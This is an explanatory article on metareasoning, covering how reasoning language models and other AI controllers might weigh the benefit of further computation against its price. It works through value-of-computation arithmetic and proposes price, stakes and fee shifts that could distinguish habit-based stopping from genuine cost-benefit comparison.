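# Changing the price of computation to test whether an AI system weighs the costs and benefits of thinking

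## What does it mean for a system to reason about the cost of its own thinking?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing and when to stop computing and act. The idea entered artificial intelligence largely through games. A chess program can always examine more positions before it moves, and *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts I. J. Good's 1968 proposal that the program should choose its computations by how much each would improve the move. Cognitive scientists later used the idea to model how people choose strategies, plan and search their memories, work reviewed in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025).

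The cost of thinking became a commercial matter once companies began to sell language models that reason before they answer. These models write out intermediate steps in tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token takes time and computing power. Every provider now sells thinking as a setting, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. OpenAI's reasoning models, for instance, accept an effort level from "none" to "max", and the company bills reasoning tokens as output tokens.

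Within a given setting, the model still has to stop somewhere, and it may write far more on one question than on the next. Something in the system may weigh what more thinking would gain against what it costs, or training may have left the model with habits of length that happened to suit the prices at the time. The two can look alike from outside while prices stay the same, which is why it is useful to change the price after training (a price shift) and see what happens.

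### One question, several steps, a price for each

Suppose a model must answer a single question, and a right answer earns 100 points, called the stakes. The model can take any number of reasoning steps before answering, but it loses a fixed number of points for each one, called the price of a step. The benefit curve shows its chance of answering correctly after each number of steps: 50% with no steps, 70% after one, 80% after two, 85% after three and 87% after four.

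The controller is whatever determines whether the model takes another step or answers. It may be a separate program, or just a network's tendency to write its end-of-thinking marker after a certain amount of text.

Real benefit curves also flatten. *Exstill* reports results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open model, on eight reasoning benchmarks. The model averages 67.1% at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, where it writes about two and a half times as many tokens. The 9.2-point gain therefore takes about 1.5 times as many extra tokens as the whole low-effort answer contains. On these averages, and at a fixed price per token, the higher setting is worth using only if a right answer is worth more than about sixteen times what the low-effort answer costs.

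Averages across questions can hide how the effect of length varies with difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to each question from three Qwen3 models and sorted the questions by how often the model got them right. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these, accuracy peaked near the typical length of a correct response and was lower for shorter and longer responses. On easier and harder questions, accuracy barely changed with length. The study compared responses that happened to be long or short, so some of the decline at great lengths may come from attempts that were long because they had already gone wrong.

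### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the weighing into a single quantity in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991). The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from a further computation, minus its cost. In the notation of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, slightly condensed:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max U(a′ | b′) ] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

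Here b is the system's present belief about the question, c is the computation on offer, and b′ is the belief it would hold afterwards. U(a | b) is the expected utility of answer a given belief b, each maximum runs over the possible answers, and E averages over the results that the computation might have. For the third step in the example above, at two different prices:

At a price of 4, the net benefit of taking another step is 100 × (0.85 − 0.80) − 4 = +1, so the system should take it. At a price of 8, the net benefit is 100 × (0.85 − 0.80) − 8 = −3, so the system should answer now.

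The change comes at a price of 5, the switching price for that state. Double the stakes and it moves to 10.

Because the benefit is calculated from two maxima, it is zero if every possible result of a computation would leave the system giving the same answer, however much the system might learn from it. Subtracting the cost assumes that it depends only on how long the computation takes, whatever action follows. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a reader's summary of Russell and Wefald's book, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is sometimes false. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) describes a Mars rover that plans its next move while a sandstorm approaches, so the cost of a minute's thought depends on where the storm is. Where the assumption holds, an experimenter can change the price of a step without changing the benefit curve.

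*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program that weighs the expected benefit of each computation against its cost. It beat a standard search program at Othello with the same evaluation function while examining fewer positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 paper that went online in 2013, describes a refined version. This version keeps taking the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then plays the best move found. Against a standard search six moves deep, it won six games out of eight and examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength, but a sixty-fold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be luck. The program's code explicitly subtracts cost from expected benefit,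 so there is no doubt that it makes the comparison, and a programmer who edits the cost changes the behaviour.

### Stopping as a sequence of decisions

So far we have considered each computation on its own, but a computation is often worth doing mainly because of the further computations it makes possible. Russell and Wefald's full definition allows for this. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) restates the value of a computation as the improvement expected from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

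That makes deciding when to stop a sequential decision problem, called the meta-level decision process. Its states are the system's possible beliefs, rather than states of the world as in an ordinary decision process. Its actions are the available computations and stopping. Each computation has a price and updates the belief according to its result. When the system stops, its reward is the expected utility of the best answer given its current belief.

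Callaway and colleagues give the example of an agent that must predict whether a share price will rise or fall. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Each time it deliberates, it gets one piece of unreliable evidence for a rise or a fall. Its belief is a pair of counts, one for each outcome, and its chance of being right is the larger count divided by the total. If the counts start at one each and the first piece of evidence favours a rise, they become 2 to 1. The agent then has a two in three chance of being right, and its expected payoff is 0.33.

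With probability 2/3, one more piece makes the counts 3 to 1 and the payoff 0.50. With probability 1/3, it makes them 2 to 2 and the payoff zero. The average payoff is still 0.33, so a controller that looks only one step ahead calculates no gain and stops at any price above zero. But a plan that draws one more piece, and then another only if the first produces a tie, has an average payoff of 0.40 and uses an average of 1.33 pieces. At a price of 0.01 per piece, this plan costs about 0.013 and raises the average payoff by 0.067.

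Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule computes, the best possible controller does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also proved that the best controller performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the price of one computation. Doubling the price halves this upper limit, so on this theory good stopping requires some sensitivity to price.

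Callaway and colleagues could solve the share-price problem exactly by working backwards from a limit of 29 computations, but this method fails on larger problems. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs and find that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds and options. Lin points to the more awkward difficulty that a system may have to run its planner to the end to work out how much planning is worthwhile, by which time it can no longer save any computation. Working this out also takes time, which needs its own budget, and so on in a regress.

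Practical controllers therefore use approximations, and many learn them. Callaway and colleagues built one that estimates the value of computation as a weighted sum of quantities that are easy to calculate: the gain from one more step, the gain from perfect information, and the cost. It learns the weights by practice, and on the share-price problem it came within 5.19% of the optimum at every price tested. But the best weights varied with the price. When the researchers fitted the sum to the exact values, the gain from perfect information had a weight of 0.76 at a price of 0.001 and 0 at a price of 0.1. So even if a controller subtracts a cost each time it decides, its decisions can still depend on the price at which it learned.

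### Where a trained network gets its budget

A language model learns how long to think through training, much of it reinforcement learning, and has no line of code that subtracts the cost of thinking from its benefit. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and a program scores each attempt, with a score that can take cost into account. An update then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

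De Sabbata and colleagues modelled their score directly on the value of computation. A chain of reasoning's score is its utility, which is the increase in the (log) probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, minus 0.1 per token. The model writes four chains per question and trains on those that score at least the average for that question. Two Llama models trained this way wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens, and were slightly more accurate, than when trained with an older method that selects chains only by whether their answers are correct. They also wrote less on questions that a model could answer without reasoning, so the training did more than shorten every chain.

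The scoring program weighs the costs and benefits of thinking, but it is unclear whether these models do. The program uses the correct answer to compute the benefit. When a model receives a new question, it doesn't have the correct answer, and its input doesn't include the price. The model may have learned to estimate the benefit for itself. It may equally have learned to recognize questions that resemble those on which long chains of reasoning raised the score during training.

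In the running example, a network can choose the best number of steps without weighing costs and benefits. At a price of 4 per step, two steps earn 72 points on average, three earn 73 and four earn 71, so training pushes the network towards three. A network that always takes three steps then earns exactly as much as one that calculates the best number each time. If some questions need no reasoning, the first network can learn to recognise them by their wording and answer at once. Its budgets will look sensible, but the comparison of costs and benefits happened in the scoring during training, and the network learned only the result. If the price rises to 8, the best choice is two steps, which earn 64 points, while the habit of taking three earns 61. The 3-point shortfall is the habit's regret, the amount by which a controller does worse than the best possible one in the same situation.

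More elaborate length penalties do not change this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one that penalizes length more heavily on easy prompts, but the training procedure still estimates the difficulty, using the model's success rate over several attempts. A length penalty also does not guarantee that a model will learn to choose suitable response lengths. When He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with a reward for correctness minus a length penalty, its responses first became shorter with no loss of accuracy. They later grew longer again, mostly because the wrong ones did, even though the reward still penalized every token.

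Some developers also give the model an effort setting as an input. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines such a setting with a linear penalty on length and a cut-off beyond which an attempt earns nothing for correctness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) uses an exponential penalty on tokens to control effort. A model trained this way receives a signal about how many tokens to use, but it is unclear whether the model uses that signal to weigh the benefit of more thinking against the penalty or has only learned to associate it with a certain length.

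A limit on length, by contrast, does not penalize tokens below the limit, but an attempt that reaches it without an answer scores nothing. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, under a limit of 4,000 tokens and then allowed it 64,000 on competition mathematics. It used about 5,000 on average, compared with 27,000 for the original model. It scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original at the training limit, but 30.2 points lower with the larger allowance. The effect was weaker when the training problems were easy enough that attempts seldom reached the limit.

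After this training, the model may have been right to stop early, even though its controller seems stuck at an old budget. When the researchers deleted its answer, appended the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times, its accuracy on the mathematics problems did not improve. Training had changed how much the model gained from further thinking as well as when it stopped.

Developers can also score a model's answers without penalizing length. Training then favors whatever length produces correct answers. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that removing the length penalty from a model with 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on computation-heavy decisions to 61.7% and made its reasoning 40% longer. About a third of its attempts reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with a tenth under the penalty that the developers adopted. Such a model still stops on its own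 for most questions, so it has a controller, even though its training never penalized longer reasoning.

It matters for AI safety whether the trainer or the trained system compares the benefits of further computation with its price, because choosing an act by comparing its expected consequences is one ingredient of agency. Some researchers propose AI systems that would only infer or predict, without pursuing any goals. Such a system still has to stop computing at some point. Stopping out of a habit learned in training is consistent with the proposal. But if the system stops because it has made that comparison itself, it is already choosing one kind of act by its expected consequences, which the design was meant to rule out.

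## Why can behaviour at familiar prices not reveal which kind of controller is at work?

A model that stops thinking at sensible points may contain any of four kinds of controller. They differ in how much of the comparison between benefit and price the model makes while answering, and how much was settled during training. If the benefit curve has a simple formula, we can calculate how closely the four controllers' behaviour can agree.

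### The best budget on a smooth benefit curve

Suppose that the chance of a right answer after n steps is

p(n) = 1 − 0.5e^(−kn)

With no steps the chance is 50%, as for a guess at a yes-or-no question. Every further step removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of error, and the constant k sets the size of that fraction. If a right answer is worth R points and a step costs c, the expected payoff is

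V(n) = R(1 − 0.5e^(−kn)) − cn

Every step has the same price here, as it does under most length penalties. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) calls such a penalty a "flat tax" on computation and objects that it penalises filler as much as an essential reasoning step.

After n steps, a little more thinking raises the expected score at a rate of 0.5Rke^(−kn) points per step and costs c points per step. The gain shrinks as n grows while the cost stays the same, so the payoff is highest where the two are equal. Solving 0.5Rke^(−kn) = c for n gives the best budget:

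n* = (1/k) ln(0.5Rk/c)

When c is greater than 0.5Rk, the logarithm is negative and the system does best to answer immediately. With k = 0.1 and R = 100, this happens at prices above 5. At a price of 1, the best budget is 10 × ln 5, or 16.1 steps (16 if the system can take only whole steps), which gives a 90% chance of a right answer. The best budget is 23.0 steps at a price of 0.5 and 9.2 steps at a price of 2.

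R and c enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling the stakes has the same effect on the best budget as halving the price. *CODA* (2026), which describes a way to train language models to match the length of their responses to a question's difficulty, relies on a similar equivalence. It balances the marginal gain in correctness against a price per token and treats a larger allowance for a hard question as a lower price for that question.

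### Four controllers

A fixed rule has a budget that does not depend on the current price. "Always take 16.1 steps" is the simplest kind, and it is perfect at a price of 1. Such a controller must track its progress, but it can ignore the price, the stakes and the benefit of a further step. Its budget may still differ between questions. In one sampling problem that Hay and colleagues analysed, if the price per sample is low enough, the best controller keeps sampling whenever its counts of successes and failures differ by at most one. A system could do this just by counting, so its budget would vary with the evidence even though it never estimated a benefit.

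A price-indexed rule sets the budget from the current price, using a learned pairing of prices and budgets stored in some form, such as a table, a formula or the weights of a network. It does not need to use information about how a step changes the chance of a right answer. One such rule is the straight line n = 27.65 − 9.24c, which passes through the best budgets at prices of 0.5 and 2. Between those prices, it is never more than 2.4 steps from the optimum.

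A stored-benefit comparison uses an estimate of the benefit of another step, fixed during training, and compares it with the current price when answering. In the example, it would store something equivalent to 5e^(−0.1n), the gain in points from another step, and continue while this exceeded the price c. It must therefore represent the benefit separately from the price and on the same scale. It can ignore everything about the present question except its type, because the estimate comes from earlier questions of that type.

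A fresh-benefit comparison estimates how much the current question would gain from further computation, given any partial results so far, and compares that gain with the price. The estimate can be crude. The one-step rule, for example, makes a fresh comparison each time but looks only one computation ahead, so it sometimes stops too early. A controller of this kind can therefore perform worse than a good fixed rule at a familiar price.

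Whether a system stores benefits or works them out afresh matters only if questions differ in ways that their type does not capture. At a price of 1 and with R = 100, the best budget is 11.5 steps for a question with k = 0.2 and 18.3 steps for one with k = 0.05. With k = 0.02, the answer improves so slowly that the best budget is zero. If a system can recognise these three types of question from their wording, it can store a curve for each and choose the same budgets as a system that works out the benefit every time.

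### Exact agreement, and errors that settle nothing

When training has used only one price, all four controllers can behave identically at that price. Testing at several familiar prices is enough to expose a fixed rule, provided the system had some way of knowing the price, because the rule still takes 16.1 steps at a price where 23.0 would be best. The other three can still match exactly. If a price-indexed rule has learned the curve n = 10 ln(5/c) rather than a straight line, it sets the same budget at every price in the range as a stored-benefit comparison with the correct benefit curve. A fresh-benefit comparison also sets those budgets on questions that all share that curve. More data from the same range will not distinguish the three.

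Mistakes do not reveal a price-indexed rule, because a system that compares a stored benefit with the price could make the same mistakes if its stored benefit were slightly wrong. The straight line takes 18.4 steps at a price of 1, where 16.1 is best. A system would follow the same line if its stored benefit for another step were 2.99 − 0.108n points after n steps and it compared that correctly with the price. After 16 steps, it would put the gain from another step at 1.26 points, when the true figure is 1.01. For any rule whose budget falls steadily as the price rises, an observer can derive a benefit curve from the budgets, whether or not the system contains one.

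Psychologists met this difficulty in experiments that paid people for accurate perception. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) thought it a good bet that any orderly way of choosing responses would yield the same data as an optimal chooser with somewhat less information. They took this to be why analyses based on optimal models almost always work. For the same reason, a good fit to an optimal model is weak evidence that the person or program calculates what the model calculates.

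### Why rewards separate the controllers even less

Controllers are even harder to tell apart by their payoffs alone. The table gives the payoffs in the example for the best controller, the fixed rule of 16.1 steps and the straight line.

| Price of a step | Best budget | Best payoff | Fixed rule: points lost | Straight line: budget | Straight line: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 83.5 | 1.5 | 23.0 | 0 |
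| 1 | 16.1 | 73.9 | 0 | 18.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 61.7 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 0 |

The straight line loses less than 0.3 points at every price between 0.5 and 2. Even the fixed rule keeps about 94% of the best payoff when the price doubles and 98% when it halves, although its budget is off by seven steps in both cases.

The slope is zero at the top of the payoff curve, so the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error and is roughly ½ck(n − n*)² points. At a price of 1, stopping one step away from the optimum loses about 0.05 points, and stopping two steps away loses about 0.2. Pannell Discussions' *Flat-earth economics* (2006) describes the same effect in farming, where a wide range of nitrogen rates on a wheat crop brings in almost as much profit as the best rate.

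Winterfeldt and Edwards write that decision analysts have "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that payoffs are flat near their maximum. In one of their examples, a person says which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each right answer. The best policy is to name an object when the probability that it is the brighter one exceeds one half. If all levels of certainty are equally common, a person who uses any cutoff from a quarter to three quarters loses at most about 8% of the best expected earnings. Choosing a new cutoff at random on every trial loses at most 12%. They also cite Rapoport and Burkheimer, who found the same flatness for stopping rules, where a person decides after each observation whether to take another. This is the case closest to a model deciding whether to think further.

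Rewards are a poor way to tell the controllers apart because expected reward changes little near the optimum. At a price of 1, the straight line earns a quarter of a point less than the best controller, but a single answer earns either 100 points or nothing before costs. If each controller answered its own random sample of questions, each sample would need more than 100,000 questions before the expected difference reached two standard errors. The step counts differ by 2.3 on average, so about 40 questions for each controller would be enough even if the counts varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 5. Raising R and c together does not help, because it increases the difference in rewards and the noise in the same proportion. Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly note that multiplying all payoffs by a constant leaves the percentage loss unchanged, though they still recommend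 larger payoffs to make people care.

The same arithmetic applies to training, which depends on differences in score. Suppose prices in training are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. The best single budget is then 13.9 steps, and a controller that used it at every price would average 70.2 points. The straight line would average 70.8 and the best possible controller 71.0. So a network gains about 0.6 points by moving from the single budget to the straight line, and at most another 0.2 by moving on to an exact comparison. Whether training produces the exact comparison may depend on chance factors such as the starting weights, or on which mechanism the network can learn most easily.

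Machine learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training domain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found such models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, and showed that they can behave very differently once in use. The same argument applies to controllers, although they decide when to stop rather than make predictions. If several mechanisms earn the same score in training, the score is no reason to expect one rather than another.

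### Learned controllers that come close to the optimum

Callaway and colleagues' learned controller, which estimates the value of computation as a weighted sum, falls between these kinds. The researchers tested it on the share-price problem and on choices among two to five options with unknown chances of success. In the choice problem, each computation reveals one piece of evidence about one option, at a price between 0.0001 and 0.1, and a success earns 1. The controller must decide which option to examine next and when to stop, and it can take at most 25 actions.

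For these choices, the weighted sum includes an extra term for the gain from knowing everything about the option in question. A search procedure found the weights in ten rounds of 1,000 practice episodes.

Averaged over all prices and numbers of options, the learned controller earned 0.6535, or 99.1% of the 0.6596 that the best possible controller earned. The one-step rule earned 0.60, and a general-purpose deep reinforcement learning network earned 0.58. Most of the learned controller's shortfall came at low prices, and above a price of 0.01 the gap was too small to detect. On a harder problem, planning a route through small branching trees, the learned controller reached 98.4% of the optimum.

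The researchers also ran a controller with a different design and no learned weights. It calculated the value of each computation by working backwards through all the further computations it might do on the same option. The two controllers' earnings differed by only 0.37%, and at prices above 0.0003 they did not differ reliably. Someone who saw only the earnings at those prices could not have told which controller produced them.

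Near-optimal scores across a thousandfold range of prices are evidence that a controller adapts to price only if the same weights were used across the whole range. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the search looks for the weights that earn the most in a given decision process. The price is part of the definition of that process, so the scores most likely belong to many controllers, each with weights fitted to its own price. The best weights on the share-price problem also changed greatly with the price of computation, which supports this interpretation. Callaway and colleagues did reuse a single set of weights in a simulated tornado emergency, where a manager must choose which cities to run weather simulations for. They fitted the weights for 20 cities and applied them to 10 and to 30. But the simulations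 had no price, only a limit on total time, so this reuse is not evidence of how the same weights would perform at a different price.

This controller is therefore a fresh-benefit comparison by design, but training fitted its weights to a particular price. Anyone can see both facts by inspecting the program, but could not infer either from the controller's earnings at the training price.

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, to choose between snacks of unknown value. At each step the network could take a noisy sample of one snack's value or make its choice. Sampling the same snack again cost 0.005 and switching to another cost 0.12, and these prices stayed the same throughout training. The network reproduced the main features of the best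 sampling policy, such as soon shifting its sampling away from the worst of three snacks. The researchers could also read an ideal observer's value estimates, and its certainty about them, from the network's internal state with almost perfect accuracy.

A controller that estimates the benefit of another sample afresh and compares it with the price would need those beliefs. But a fixed rule could use them just as well, by stopping once the leading snack is far enough ahead for the current level of certainty. Training would have tuned the required lead to the two prices. The network had no separate input for the price, but it could get information about it from the reward for its previous action, which included the charge for sampling. Since the prices never changed, it could earn just as much without using that information.

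## Which changes to costs and benefits would separate the controllers?

An experimenter can tell the controllers apart by changing something that stayed constant in training, because the system could not have learned a budget for the new case. The table shows what each controller would do after four such changes to the running example, in which a right answer earns 100 points, a step costs 1 and k is 0.1. It assumes that training prices ranged from 0.5 to 2, that the stakes and the benefit curve never varied, and that the system can detect a new price or new stakes. The price-indexed rule is again the straight line n = 27.65 − 9.24c.

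| Change | Fixed rule | Price-indexed rule | Stored-benefit comparison | Fresh-benefit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Price falls to 0.1 | 16.1 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Stakes double to 200 | 16.1 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Stakes and price both double | 16.1 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Slower benefit, k = 0.02 | 16.1 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 0 |

These tests and the less familiar ones that follow are proposals. Researchers have run versions of several, mostly for other purposes, but nobody appears to have tried the rest on a language model.

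### A price outside the training range

At a price of 0.1, steps are worth taking until the gain from another step falls to 0.1 points, which happens after 39.1 steps. A controller that compares benefit with price stops there, whether its estimate of the benefit is stored or fresh. The fixed rule still stops after 16.1 steps. The price-indexed rule follows a straight line that is close to the best budgets for prices between 0.5 and 2. But the best budget rises more and more steeply as the price approaches zero, so at 0.1 this rule stops 12 steps too early.

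A controller that had learned the price-indexed rule n = 10 ln(5/c) would also take 39.1 steps. The test can therefore rule out a fixed rule or a crude pairing of prices with budgets, but no price, however extreme, can rule out a pairing that follows this curve.

Some ways of telling a model the penalty for computation make it easy to learn how reasoning length should vary with that penalty. The prompts used to train *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* contain an effort number from 1 to 100, and the penalty per token shrinks exponentially as that number rises. The model's developers assume, as in the running example, that the benefit of further reasoning decays exponentially, so the best length is a straight-line function of the effort number. A model that had learned only to add a fixed number of tokens per point of effort would reason for the same length at every setting, including settings not used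 in training, as a model that fully compared costs and benefits.

The developers call this derivation a local approximation and warn that actual lengths may differ from it. Even so, a smooth response to such a setting is poor evidence that the system weighs costs and benefits, because either mechanism would produce it. Deducting points for each step is a better test, because the simplest rule and the best rule differ on that scale.

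*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that can respond to an ambiguous question by guessing what the user meant, answering several interpretations at once, or asking for clarification. The prompt gives a cost for each clarifying question and for each word of the answer. After training, the assistant also adapted to cost values that had not occurred in training, whereas models given only instructions and examples did not take the costs into account. These costs apply to questions and words addressed to a user rather than to private reasoning, but the decision has the same form: asking is worthwhile if it costs less than the accuracy it is expected to add.

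Lin varied the cost of thinking from 1 to 15 for a planning program whose code estimates the value of computation. Without retuning, the program beat the best fixed amount of planning at each cost, while the best fixed amount changed with the cost. This is expected, because the program explicitly compares the costs and benefits of thinking. Such a program is worth including in any set of tests to confirm that a system that makes this comparison can pass.

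### Different stakes

If the stakes double while the price stays at 1, every step gains twice as many points, and both comparisons continue to 23.0 steps. A price-indexed rule keeps the same budget, whatever the shape of its curve, because the price has not changed. The stakes test therefore identifies the logarithmic rule that passes the price test. The test compares each controller's budget with its own budget at the old stakes. The difference is 6.9 steps for the comparisons and zero for the other two controllers.

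The test works only if the stakes were constant in training. If they varied, a network could pass both tests by learning a budget for each ratio of stakes to price, without representing the benefit of a step.

Language models may have learned from human writing that important questions deserve long answers, and so may write more whenever a prompt mentions a large prize. Doubling the stakes and the price together checks for this. A controller that compares costs and benefits still takes 16.1 steps, because only the ratio of stakes to price affects its choice, while the price-indexed rule falls to 9.2 steps. A model with one habit for large prizes and another for high prices would stay at the same number of steps only if the two effects happened to cancel. The fixed rule also stays the same, as does any system that ignores both numbers, so an unchanged result is evidence of a comparison only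 if the system has already responded to price and to stakes separately.

In Lin's experiments, raising the cost of each move made a better route more valuable, much like raising the stakes, and the planning program again beat every fixed amount of planning. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an exam to test how language models respond to stakes. Several mathematics questions, each with a visible point value, shared one token budget, and the researchers reassigned the values while keeping the questions the same. The number of tokens that seven models used on a question hardly depended on its value. The price of a token in this exam is the points it could have earned on another question, so doubling all the values would change nothing. The exam can therefore test only how models respond to the questions' relative values.

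### Slower progress on a familiar-looking question

The stored-benefit and fresh-benefit comparisons give different results only in the last row of the table. With k = 0.02, each step removes too little of the remaining chance of error to be worth a point. The stored-benefit comparison still uses the old curve and takes 16.1 steps, while the fresh-benefit comparison answers at once.

The slow questions must look like the fast ones, or a system could pass the test with a second stored curve. An experimenter might build both kinds from one template and make the difference depend on numbers whose effect appears only when the system works through the question.

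Setting k = 0.02 simplifies the arithmetic but is risky in practice, because the first step's benefit almost exactly equals its cost. If a controller using the fresh-benefit comparison overestimated k as 0.03, it would take 13.5 steps, which is hard to distinguish from 16.1. If the true k were 0.01, the controller would stop immediately even if its estimate were twice as high. The system may also need to take a few steps before it can tell that progress is slow, so the experimenter needs to decide beforehand how many steps still count as a pass.

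A more drastic version makes thinking useless, for example by leaving out a fact needed to answer the question. Godara and Alemán prove, for their model of repeated choices, that the best controller never computes further unless the computation will change its immediate choice. Unanswerable questions would be a clear test of whether the system estimates benefit at all, though it could learn to recognise them as a type.

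The most informative of the basic tests is probably to change the benefit of thinking while keeping the price, the stakes and the look of the question constant. It also seems to be the only one that nobody has run on a language model.

### A fee for starting to think

A large enough collection of learned pairings could cover every price, level of stakes and recognisable type of question, but a new form of charge is harder to prepare for.

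Suppose the system must pay a one-off fee before its first step, and each step still costs 1 point. Thinking for 16.1 steps earns 73.9 points on average and answering immediately earns 50, so thinking is worth 23.9 points. A fee below that should change nothing, because once the system has paid it, the gain and cost of each further step are the same. A higher fee should stop thinking altogether. A controller that weighs costs and benefits would therefore average 16.1 steps at a fee of 23 and take none at a fee of 25. The threshold rises to 33.5 points if each step costs 0.5 and falls to 11.7 if each step costs 2. A fee of 20 should thus have no effect when a step costs 1 but end all thinking when a step costs 2.

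A price-indexed rule stores no budget for a fee, so it might ignore the fee or treat it as a higher price per step. A fee of 10 spread over 16 steps adds about 0.6 to the price per step, and at a price of 1.6 the straight line gives about 13 steps. Reasoning that gets gradually shorter as the fee rises would suggest that the system has learned to write less when thinking is expensive, without working out what it gains by thinking.

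A system that compares costs and benefits can also fail this test if it looks only one computation ahead. The first step raises the expected score by 4.8 points and costs 1, so this one-step rule would stop at any fee above 3.8. Fees between about 4 and 23 therefore separate a system that weighs only the next step from one that weighs the whole course of thinking. To pass, a system that stores the benefit must store it as a curve it can add up, not just as a habit of stopping when the next step no longer seems worthwhile.

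A ceiling on the total charge reverses the test. Suppose the system loses 1 point for each of its first 20 steps and nothing for later steps, and can take at most 60. The best plan is now to use all 60 steps, which earns 79.9 points, compared with 73.9 for stopping at 16.1 steps. If the ceiling is 30 points, stopping at 16.1 steps is best again. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a length penalty that had a ceiling, so this form of charge would not be new to it. The one-off fee would be new to most models, and no published test of a language model seems to include one.

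### Other unfamiliar forms

Godara and Alemán note that research on metareasoning usually assumes a constant cost per computation, but the price could instead rise with each step. If the first step costs about 0.5 and each later step costs 0.1 more than the one before, the gain from another step equals its price after 11.2 steps. A price-indexed rule that sets its budget once, from the opening price, takes 23.0 steps. If the same rule checks the price again at every step, it stops after 12.0, almost exactly where a controller that compares gain with price does. The test therefore shows mainly whether a system keeps track of the price as it goes.

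A falling price separates the controllers better. If the first five steps cost 6 points each and later ones cost 0.5, the best plan is to take 23 steps, for a net gain of 6 points over answering immediately. A rule based only on the current price never gets past the first step.

Lin tested two charges for thinking that depended on the agent's circumstances. In one simulated world, the charge was ten times as high at the starting point as elsewhere, and the agent did well by moving away before it planned. In another, a wind carried the agent along as it planned, usually away from the goal. The agent gained little there, and planning for a fixed one to three cycles was close to the best possible. So even explicitly comparing costs and benefits can fail when the charge takes an awkward form, and a fixed rule can sometimes do better.

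One change is to add a thorough kind of step (k = 0.2) to the example, alongside the ordinary kind (k = 0.1). One thorough step reduces the chance of error as much as two ordinary ones, so the system should switch to thorough steps when they cost less than twice as much as ordinary ones. If a thorough step costs 3 points, the system should use only ordinary steps. If the price falls to 1.5, it should take 9.5 thorough steps and no ordinary ones. A price-indexed rule trained only at prices above the switching point would never have used thorough steps, so nothing in its training would lead it to start using them when the price fell.

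*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a coding agent that had to read a data file in an unknown format. The agent could check one detail of the format at a time or run its full program straight away, and the cost of a run relative to a check varied eightfold. An agent trained by reinforcement learning made at least one check before its first run at every cost ratio, although all the ratios had occurred in training. Agents that also received estimates of how likely each format was did adjust to the ratio. This suggests that the first agent failed to adjust mainly because it lacked an estimate of the benefit of checking, not because it was unable to compare costs and benefits.

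*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) also sets prices for tools, some of which do the work of several others in one call. Agents must find the cheapest way to complete a travel-planning task. When prices changed without notice partway through, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, followed the cheapest path about 20 percentage points less often. The prices are for using tools rather than for thinking. An agent also has to notice a price change before it can respond, so the drop could come from failing to notice the change, failing to adjust to it, or both.

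If each step earns half a point instead of costing one, a system that compares costs and benefits has no reason to stop before it reaches its limit. The straight line, extended to a price of −0.5, stops after 32.3 steps. The logarithmic rule gives no budget, since a negative number has no logarithm, so a payment is another way to detect this rule, which passes every ordinary price test. The experimenter should expect padding, which is the correct response here.

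**An unfamiliar unit.** Suppose a step costs 100 cents and a point is worth 100 cents. Only the way the price is written has changed, so a controller that compares costs and benefits still takes 16.1 steps if it converts the units correctly. A controller that reacts only to the number 100 stops at once. A system could also fail by converting the units incorrectly, so the experimenter should first test its ability to convert them as a separate task.

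Lin's planning program had charges that varied from place to place. Apart from that, only the test with two kinds of computation seems to have a counterpart in published work on AI systems.

### Choosing where to test

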